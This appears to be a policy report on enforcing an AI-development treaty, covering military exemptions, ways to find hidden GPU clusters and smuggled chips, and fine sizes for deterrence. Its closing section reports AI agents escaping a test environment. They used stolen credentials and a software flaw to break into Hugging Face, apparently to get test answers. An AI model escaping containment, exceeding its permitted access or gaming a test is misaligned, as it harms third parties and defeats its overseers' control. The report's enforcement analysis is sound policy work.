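Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and place their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. Because the treaty doesn't forbid submarine reactors, the negotiators of the standard safeguards agreement wrote paragraph 14, which lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use (VCDNP, 2023).

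The procedure is stricter than anything in the two AI texts. *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood 2017) explains that the state must tell the IAEA about the activity and promise that the material won't go into weapons. The two sides then agree on when safeguards will stop and resume and what the state will report in the meantime, including the total quantity and composition of the exempt material. The IAEA doesn't approve the military activity or learn its secrets. Carlson (2021) points out that the IAEA may therefore be unable to verify that nobody has diverted the submarine fuel, even though the ban on weapons still covers it.

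The paragraph 14 exemption hardly mattered for decades. Canada discussed an arrangement with the IAEA in the late 1980s, when it wanted nuclear submarines. The IAEA's staff preferred to keep the uranium under safeguards for as long as possible, while Canada considered withdrawing it before sending it abroad for enrichment. Canada also considered avoiding paragraph 14 by having a foreign military supply its own military directly. It then gave up the plan. In 1991, Brazil and Argentina negotiated different wording, which treats nuclear propulsion as a peaceful use and provides for "special procedures" instead of a withdrawal.

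Interest in the provision revived in 2021, when the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear submarines under the AUKUS pact. The IAEA's chief warned that other countries could follow, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021). The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026) reported that in September 2026 South Korea notified the agency it wanted to begin talks under the same provision. Two months later the agency's chief welcomed South Korea's commitment to its non-proliferation duties, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

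China has objected most persistently. The IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the People's Republic of China* (2025) contains China's summary of a workshop on AUKUS that China hosted. China's main complaint is that nuclear-armed states would transfer weapons-grade uranium to a state without nuclear weapons, outside safeguards. By April 2025 the subject had been on the agenda of the IAEA's governing bodies 17 times, and no state had concluded an arrangement under the provision. Workshop participants disagreed about whether the board must approve such an arrangement. An earlier edition of the IAEA's glossary referred to "prior approval", but the 2022 edition mentions only reporting to the board. The dispute was still on the board's agenda in September 2026, when Britain replied to critics on behalf of the three partners (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right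 of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, 2026).

Copying paragraph 14 into an AI treaty would let a party end monitoring of its chips once they reached a military site. This gap would be more dangerous for chips than it is for nuclear fuel. A navy that wanted a bomb would need time and equipment to remove the fuel from a reactor and process it, while a military could start a banned training run on its chips without moving them.

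### How a private developer's work could become exempt

By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had also introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security agencies that handle classified information. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

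These deals mostly cover the use of models, and none is evidence that a company has hidden a training run. But they create relationships that developers could exploit under a broadly worded exemption. A developer could describe its next large model as a defence project. The Pentagon would classify the work and move it to an approved data centre that officials without security clearance cannot enter. The civilian regulator would then have to accept the Pentagon's word that the purpose was military. Once training finished, the developer could sell a modified version to the public.

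In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, installed OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer and moved the machine to a classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia processors, each roughly as powerful as an H100. At the training speed assumed earlier, they would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion to add about 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for the US government, including capacity for secret and top-secret work. One percent of that power would run about 9,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and other equipment. Those chips could reach the ceiling in about 30 hours.

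In October 2025, the US Air Force offered companies land on five bases for AI data centres. A private data centre on a base might serve ordinary commercial customers even though the military controls access to the site. An exemption for "military sites" would cover it, but one for "military purposes" would not, so treaty drafters should avoid defining an exemption by location.

Outsiders know less about China's arrangements. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of China's armed forces and their suppliers. The accusation came from a rival government, but it shows why an exemption for defence contractors would worry the American government as much as the Chinese one.

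### Which agency could inspect a classified site

In the United States, several agencies could help enforce an AI treaty within military and intelligence programmes. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects contractors that hold classified information, but it checks whether they protect that information, not how many operations their chips perform. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency escorts foreign arms inspectors at military sites and knows how to prepare for their visits. It has no power to regulate training runs, though a new law could give it that power.

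The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, can also audit secret programmes. The defence secretary can stop an audit on national-security grounds, but must then explain the decision to Congress. That at least creates a record, which the president's power under the chemical weapons law does not clearly do.

The regulation of the US Navy's nuclear reactors is a more promising model. Naval Reactors, an office of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, sets and enforces their safety rules, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't license them. The office's director serves for eight years, longer than most commanders or ministers. A similar office for military AI could employ engineers with security clearances to read job logs and count chips. The Department of Energy has many of the right people, but it also runs the Venado supercomputer, so the office would have to be independent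 of the department's laboratories.

Even a competent office of this kind would mainly reassure its own government. Neither China nor the United States would have reason to believe the other's report that its own site complied with the treaty. In China the armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, and a civilian ministry would have little chance of inspecting them against the commission's wishes. The European Commission has no general power to inspect member states' military sites.

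Russia's experience suggests that a leader's consent may not be enough to open military sites to inspection. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered it ended, and Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to exchange visits. Western teams saw several nominally civilian sites but never got into the main military laboratories. Foreign governments could not tell whether Yeltsin was unwilling or unable to open them.

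### Whether an AI treaty needs an exemption

The practical argument for exemptions is that governments won't ratify without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exclusions in the Council of Europe's convention as the usual ones needed to satisfy many countries. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, noted the defence exemption in a favourable review of the convention and listed the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU among the first signatories. The exemption probably helped persuade them to sign, but the convention also requires little of signatories, which could explain their willingness just as well. Signing also did not commit them to ratify.

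The chemical weapons treaty is evidence against this argument. Its 193 parties accepted a ban that covers their own armed forces, and the US Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26. Congress gave the president the power to refuse inspections only 18 months after that vote, so the power was not a condition of ratification, although it may have helped the implementing law to pass. The comparison is imperfect because many armed forces had come to see chemical weapons as of limited use, whereas they expect a great deal from AI and would give it up less readily.

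Opponents reply that an exemption would defeat the purpose of the ban, because if superintelligence would escape human control, it would be no safer for being built by a military. An exemption for a trusted government project has the same flaw. If training above the ceiling is too dangerous for a company, the project would need some reason to think it could control the result.

This objection is convincing for the MIRI draft, which assumes that a single failure could be fatal. It is weaker for agreements like the Council of Europe's convention, which can exempt the army and still protect people from a biased welfare system. It also applies more to exemptions from the training limits than to exemptions for running existing models. An army could use a permitted model to plan supply routes without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence.

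Scher and colleagues at MIRI try to avoid an outright exemption. Their training ban covers a party's own agencies as well as its companies, but Article VII, paragraph 5, allows different monitoring at sensitive sites, with more automated checks, less physical access for foreigners and tighter security around inspectors. In their commentary, they accept that intelligence agencies and armed forces may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must still verify what their data centres do. If the Technical Body can't get enough assurance, Article VII requires the party to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off.

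The idea resembles managed access, which lets inspectors answer a specific question while the host hides unrelated secrets. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a host may cover its computers, limit what a sample test reveals, and let inspectors pick a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern some other way. The U.S. Code allows for agreements with the OPCW that list areas, computers and records closed to inspection. The 2025 inspections at Porton Down show that military secrecy doesn't rule out such visits.

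Cabling may be the easiest part of an AI data centre to check without reading secrets. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 methods, training needs far more bandwidth between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a military data centre had only slow connections while every screen stayed covered. This would work for a site that only runs existing models, provided nobody could swap the cables after the visit, but not for Venado, which runs weapons simulations that also need fast connections. Such a site would need power meters, trusted monitoring software or permanent inspectors, and researchers have not yet shown that the first two would work against a determined government.

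A quota would not solve this either, because an allowance small enough to be safe would be too small to matter to most armed forces. The chemical weapons treaty lets each party keep up to one tonne of its most restricted chemicals for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. A similar allowance of 1,000 unmonitored H100s would be modest by military standards, but those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

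The draft's articles also conflict, because paragraph 5 relaxes chip monitoring but not Article IV's rules for approving training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Read literally, the draft would require a Chinese official to approve a large Pentagon training run on classified files, which Washington would almost certainly refuse to accept.

Armed forces could avoid some of these approvals by staying below the threshold. 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 on about 45 billion more tokens, which would cover a very large collection of military documents. For larger training runs, the treaty would need either cleared inspectors from a country both sides trusted or a rule that armed forces must forgo them. The second option is simpler, and a government that believed the draft's premise about superintelligence should be able to accept it.

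### What Trump and Xi agreed

The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 is about decisions in war, not the development of military AI. In the same interview, which AsiaOne reported, Bessent gave both the wording about major military operations and a broader version, that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A single drone strike or cyberattack might fall under the broader version but not the narrower one.

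Neither version limits training, chips or intelligence work, and neither provides for inspections. There appears to be no public joint text to settle what "major" or "involved" means. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement also included no way to check compliance.

Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Either military could therefore train a model far above the MIRI ceiling without breaching the understanding, as long as a person approved each major operation.

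## Finding unlicensed clusters and smuggled chips

An owner who never applies for a licence won't appear in any register, so the government needs other evidence, such as a seller's invoices, electricity records or a tip from a technician.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of a limit on computing into three problems:

- Preventing escape means stopping people from misusing chips that are already in monitored sites.
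- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition means making sure that every new chip goes from the factory into a monitored site.
- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

They then consider how each problem changes as a violation requires fewer chips. Preventing escape gets more expensive but stays feasible, because inspectors monitor each chip individually and can cut power to the whole building as a last resort. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition also stays feasible, because new chips come from very few factories. Detecting hidden capacity fails first, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and resembles a larger number of ordinary buildings. The eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus mostly on preventing escape.

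### Sales, customs and bank records

Chip designers know who bought from them, and server makers and distributors know many of the later buyers. Invoices cover sales of any size, so they can reveal a purchase of even three servers. But chips become harder to trace with each resale, and a private second-hand sale may leave no record that the manufacturer can see.

Customs officials can compare one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though trade figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as inconsistent rules for goods in transit. The comparison works only for large flows, because sixteen H100s worth $500,000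 would be too small to notice in totals of this size. It also doesn't show where the servers went after they arrived.

Bank records show who paid, and they are most useful when a payment is unusual for the business, such as when a company with no assets suddenly receives millions of dollars from abroad. But American banks file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, and half a million dollars is a normal sum for a company to spend on computers. Financial investigators will therefore have more success investigating a named suspect than searching generally for small clusters.

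### Satellite images and electricity use

Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s might occupy only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings of that size have cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts.

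The table shows how quickly a site becomes ordinary as it shrinks. The last row extends their figures to the MIRI limit.

| H100s | Continuous power | Cooling visible from outside | Other places that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, large supermarkets |
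| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |
| 16 | About 16 to 22 kW | One or two small units, or none | Almost any workshop or restaurant |

Electricity use doesn't help much in finding a small cluster, because sixteen H100s use less power than one fast charger for electric cars. An owner who generates electricity on site may not appear in the utility's records. Intercepting network traffic doesn't help much either, because most of the traffic from a training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, but they have to be near the building, so someone must already suspect it.

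Combining weak signals makes hidden clusters easier to find. Suppose a country has a million businesses that use power in much the same way as a hundred-chip cluster, and fifty of them are hiding one. A test that flags 90% of the hidden clusters and 1% of the innocent businesses would produce 45 good leads and about 10,000 false ones. Checking those leads with a second, equally accurate test based on unrelated evidence would leave about 40 good leads and 100 false ones, which a small team could investigate. Nobody has shown that tests this accurate exist for such small sites.

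The figure of 10,000 H100s is less certain than it seems because it comes from one open-source analysis that included very few small sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. But the figure is also based on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Legal obstacles matter most for the smallest sites. In 1986 the US Supreme Court let environmental officials photograph a Dow chemical plant from the air without a warrant, but in 2001 it held that police needed a warrant to scan a house with a thermal camera. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that a city was searching homes when it collected detailed smart-meter readings, although the search was reasonable because the city was not looking for crimes. An agency could therefore survey warehouses fairly freely but would have more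 trouble investigating someone who kept sixteen chips in a home garage.

### Tips from insiders

A tip can reveal a site of any size if someone who knows about it is willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and noted that both have strong precedents, though they were mainly thinking of secret government projects. Tips may work better against companies, which can sue or dismiss employees who talk but, unlike governments, can't imprison them.

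The chance that an insider exposes a project depends heavily on how many insiders it has. If each had an independent 5% chance of reporting the site in a given year, a project with 100 insiders would have a 99% chance of exposure that year, and one with five would have a 23% chance. The real chance for a small project is probably lower, because its leader can pick people who share the project's aims.

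Rewards can improve these odds. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. In 2023 it awarded nearly $279 million to one person. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would offer similar rewards for tips about chip smuggling.

Rewards that depend on large penalties work better against a billion-dollar smuggling ring than against a small hidden cluster. The owner of sixteen H100s might never pay a $1 million penalty, in which case the informant would get nothing. An AI treaty agency should instead offer fixed rewards from public funds. It should also offer immunity to minor participants, since the people who know most about a secret training run will usually have worked on it.

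Regulators have to follow up on the tips they receive. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, repeatedly warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff's fund from 2000. The SEC did not uncover the fraud, which continued until Madoff confessed in December 2008.

### Why an untraced chip is not always a hidden one

Epoch AI's public data give a rough idea of how much computing capacity could be hidden. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only about 3 million, or 15% of the total, in the facilities it has catalogued.

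Most of the other 85% are probably in ordinary commercial sites that nobody has yet added to Epoch AI's catalogue, which covers only large data centres that researchers can confirm from public sources. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million to China as a whole, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Some of these chips are untraced for innocent reasons. For example, nobody may have asked a hospital about its server. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, though any actual hidden cluster would almost certainly be much smaller.

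Conversely, a chip with a known owner may not be where the owner says it is. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company mentioned earlier, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). A register based only on sales would list all 136,000 as traced. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the roughly 50,000 uncatalogued processors reached China.

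### How many chips smugglers have moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and enforcement of those controls is the best available test of whether a government can keep chips from forbidden users. Diversion, the movement of lawfully made goods to a forbidden user or use, has been extensive. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's. That is enough for almost 39,000 clusters of seventeen H100s, the smallest size the MIRI draft covers.

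Epoch AI reached this estimate by combining the results of two methods. First, it added up alleged smuggling cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each sold, which gave 700,000.

Both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that the public learns of about a quarter of diverted chips, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the alleged total. Sellers are somewhat easier to observe. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips in a partial search of three Chinese online marketplaces, though it considered the sellers' stock figures unreliable.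 CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000, but Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

Even a 3% leak, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, is far too high for an AI treaty. It might be tolerable for an export control meant to slow a rival down, but it would defeat a ban that must never fail.

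### What the prosecutions show

The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager in Taiwan and a contractor, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The three allegedly arranged for a front company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth of these servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025.

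Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious and, as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly got the holds lifted and arranged for a friendly auditor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025, but prosecutors say the defendants had put out non-working replicas. The defendants allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and surveillance cameras recorded the work.

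The charges came about two years after the alleged scheme began and ten months after the $510 million of shipments. The department did not say in its announcement what first alerted investigators. The contractor pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while the manager remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the three deceived it.

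Investigators moved faster in Houston. Alan Hsu and his company, Hao Global, exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Police arrested Hsu that May, about seven months after the scheme began, and he pleaded guilty in October. KEDT (2025) reported that the local US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets that received more than $50 million in transfers tied to China. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China. At the training speed assumed earlier, those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in under a week.

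A smaller case in Florida took much longer. Four people allegedly began conspiring in September 2023 and bought chips through Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a property deal. They sent 400 A100s, an older Nvidia model, to China between October 2024 and January 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Agents stopped two later shipments and arrested all four people in November 2025.

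On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested a California technology company owner accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

These arrests show that investigators can uncover large schemes, partly because catching one smuggler exposes that person's earlier deals. They also show that most of the chips may be gone by the time of an arrest. A late arrest can still deter other smugglers, but under an AI treaty, the buyer might already have used the chips to train a model.

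### What a treaty would change

Export controls are in some ways harder to enforce than a treaty would be, because the receiving country's government doesn't help. Selling the controlled chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes. Even friendly governments may lack a suitable law. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan indicted several Nvidia employees over servers sent to China, according to *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China* (Dent, 2026). *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports nine defendants, including one Nvidia manager, and explains that breaking American chip controls is not itself a crime in Taiwan. Prosecutors therefore had to rely on other charges, such as breach of trust.

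If the United States, China and Taiwan all made it a crime to own undeclared chips, police could search for the buyer as well as the seller, which would probably reduce smuggling a great deal. But a secret developer would need far fewer chips than the Chinese market has absorbed. In one case, Taiwanese officials seized 56 of 130 servers, and the other 74 allegedly reached China. With the usual eight chips each, those 74 would have the computing power of roughly 1,300 H100s, about 80 times the MIRI limit.

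The United States is also closing some smuggling routes. According to EconoTimes, the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. A front company in those countries would have to deceive licensing officials as well as its supplier.

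### New chips and old ones

Governments have a much better chance of controlling chips that factories have not made yet. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at a few sites and follow them to monitored data centres. If a factory refused, governments could stop its supplies. Scher and Thiergart also think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may learn to spread a training run across many small sites.

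Counting chips at the factory may not be enough. The chips in the American smuggling cases came from a small group of manufacturers, and smugglers diverted them after a lawful sale. Even TSMC does not always know whom it is supplying. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC component, although TSMC could not legally supply Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese customer whose order matched the component. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

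A treaty would need an unbroken record of each chip from the factory until an inspector had seen it running at a declared site. Replicas like those in the Super Micro case would fail that inspection. Chips that report their own location could help later, but Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

None of these measures finds the chips that people already own. If governments registered 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, about 20,000 would remain unregistered, enough for nearly 1,200 clusters of seventeen chips. If each chip matched an H100, a single cluster of all of them could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

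Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search has to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement, if no new chips can leak out afterwards. The hidden stock would also wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days, a rate equivalent to about 9% of the chips a year. If every such fault were permanent, a hidden stock would halve in just over seven years at that rate.

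Better training methods could easily outpace that decline. Even if a research ban limited efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, reaching a given ability after seven years would take one-seventeenth of the computation. Half the chips could then do about eight times as much as the full stock could at the start.

Governments should do most of the work of finding existing chips before the treaty takes effect, ideally before owners expect it, because sellers still have recent invoices and most buyers have no reason yet to hide their chips. Governments could order sellers to preserve those records now, long before agreeing on any limit on training.

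## Fines, prison terms and shutdown orders

A government that finds an illegal training run can fine the company, prosecute the people responsible or order the company to stop. Fines are usually the easiest option, since they cost the state little and may bring in money. But a fine deters a company only if breaking the law costs the company more, on average, than it gains.

### How large a fine would have to be

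Most thinking about deterrence starts from an essay by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as a set of spending and sentencing choices. Money for police and courts affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and legislators choose the size and form of the punishment. In the simplest version, *G* is the gain from an offence, *p* is the chance that the government detects and punishes it, and *F* is the fine. The fine deters the offence only if:

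*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a company expects to gain $2 billion from a banned training run and sees a 20% chance of punishment. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. If the law caps fines at 3% of annual turnover and the company has revenue of $60 billion, the most it can lose is $1.8 billion, and its expected loss is only $360 million. Even if more inspectors made punishment certain, the company would still come out $200 million ahead. At a 20% risk, the cap would have to be almost 17% of turnover to deter it. If the regulator also confiscated the $2 billion gain, the fine would still need to exceed $8 billion.

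The formula leaves out delay, which works in the offender's favour, and some things that companies fear, such as losing customers, government contracts or a licence. Doubling *p* has the same effect in the formula as doubling *F*, but the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. His evidence comes mostly from ordinary crime, so it may not apply to corporate decisions.

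The gain from a violation is the hardest number to estimate. If a developer thought the first superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion, the fine would have to exceed $5 trillion to deter it at the same 20% risk of being fined, and hardly any company could pay that.

Small companies reach this limit much sooner. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the legal economist Steven Shavell, analyses offenders who can't pay for the harm they cause. A start-up with $300 million in assets and a 20% chance of being fined has an expected loss of at most $60 million, whether the statute sets the fine at $300 million or $10 billion. Its investors can lose only what they put in. Someone with a hidden cluster of about sixteen chips may own little else. A government could require licensees to post a deposit or buy insurance, and could make parent companies liable for their subsidiaries. These measures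 would not affect people who never apply for a licence.

### The penalties in AI law today

No major jurisdiction caps training runs yet, so none of the fines in AI law was set for a banned run. The table shows how the existing maximums would compare with the same $2 billion gain if an implementing law copied them and applied them to the same company.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for this company | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
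|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.8 billion | Even 100% is too low |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | $4.2 billion | 48% |
| China's personal data law | 5% of turnover or 50 million yuan | $3 billion | 67% |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | Even 100% is too low |
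| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for one repeat violation | Even 100% is too low |

The EU's 7% maximum fine applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring. The 3% maximum requires proof that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently", according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For the act's other fines, start-ups face the lower of the percentage and the fixed amount, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*. This protects small firms from ruin but further limits the fines a treaty regulator could threaten them with.

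China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service, but mostly refer to older laws for penalties. Under those laws, the Chinese internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022 for mishandling personal data. It also fined Didi's chief executive and president one million yuan each.

The American state fines are tiny by comparison. A company with revenue of $60 billion earns $1 million in about nine minutes.

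### How regulators have used them

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described accidents at AI laboratories as the first real test of the EU's AI rules. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of a serious incident at OpenAI from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer yet.

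In California, the allegations under SB 53 come from a small nonprofit, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune. By September the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. OpenAI had promised in May to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control, but its reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained none, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it did assess the models under a different framework.

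Three proven violations of SB 53 would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. The law's design is a bigger problem than the size of the fines. It mainly punishes companies for breaking their own published promises, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. A treaty ceiling in FLOP would at least be the same for everyone. Outside audits would raise the chance of detecting violations. An Illinois bill requires annual outside audits and reports of critical safety failures within 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine.

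### What exporters have paid

American export controls carry much heavier penalties. The Commerce Department can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and individuals who deliberately break the rules face up to 20 years in prison. Three recent settlements show how the penalties compare with the value of the transactions involved.

| Company and year of settlement | Illegal sales | Penalty | Penalty as a multiple of sales |
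|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023: hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 |
| Cadence, 2025: chip-design tools for a Chinese military university | $45 million | $140 million | 3.1 |
| Applied Materials, 2026: chip-making machines for SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2 |

A company cares about the profit on a sale more than the price. The Commerce Department estimated that Seagate's fine was more than twice its profit from the drives, so a similar exporter would be deterred only if it thought it had roughly an even chance of being punished. The Applied Materials penalty was a much stronger deterrent because it was double the sale price. Even if half that price had been profit, a one-in-four chance of the penalty would have cancelled the expected gain.

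This formula would work well against people who sell chips illegally, but badly against people who train models on them. The 280,000 H100-hours needed to reach 10^24 FLOP would cost between $560,000 and $840,000 at 2025 rental prices, so a fine of twice that would be less than $2 million. An implementing law would have to tie the fine to the company's turnover or to what the model might earn.

### The Hugging Face intrusion and the California suit

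The clearest test of how American law treats a dangerous accident at an AI company began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped that environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face believed they were after the answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

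California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of it from Hugging Face days later. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported, so an authority that relied on public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of them.

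OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The penalty for an unfair practice is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts. Counting 80 incidents against each of the two defendants would bring the total to $400,000, but counting every misleading statement to a customer could bring it far higher. In an earlier case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted about 240,000 deceptive communications at $1,250 each and made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million. Under this method, a company that misleads millions of customers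 about safety could face a much larger penalty than one that secretly carries out a single very dangerous training run.

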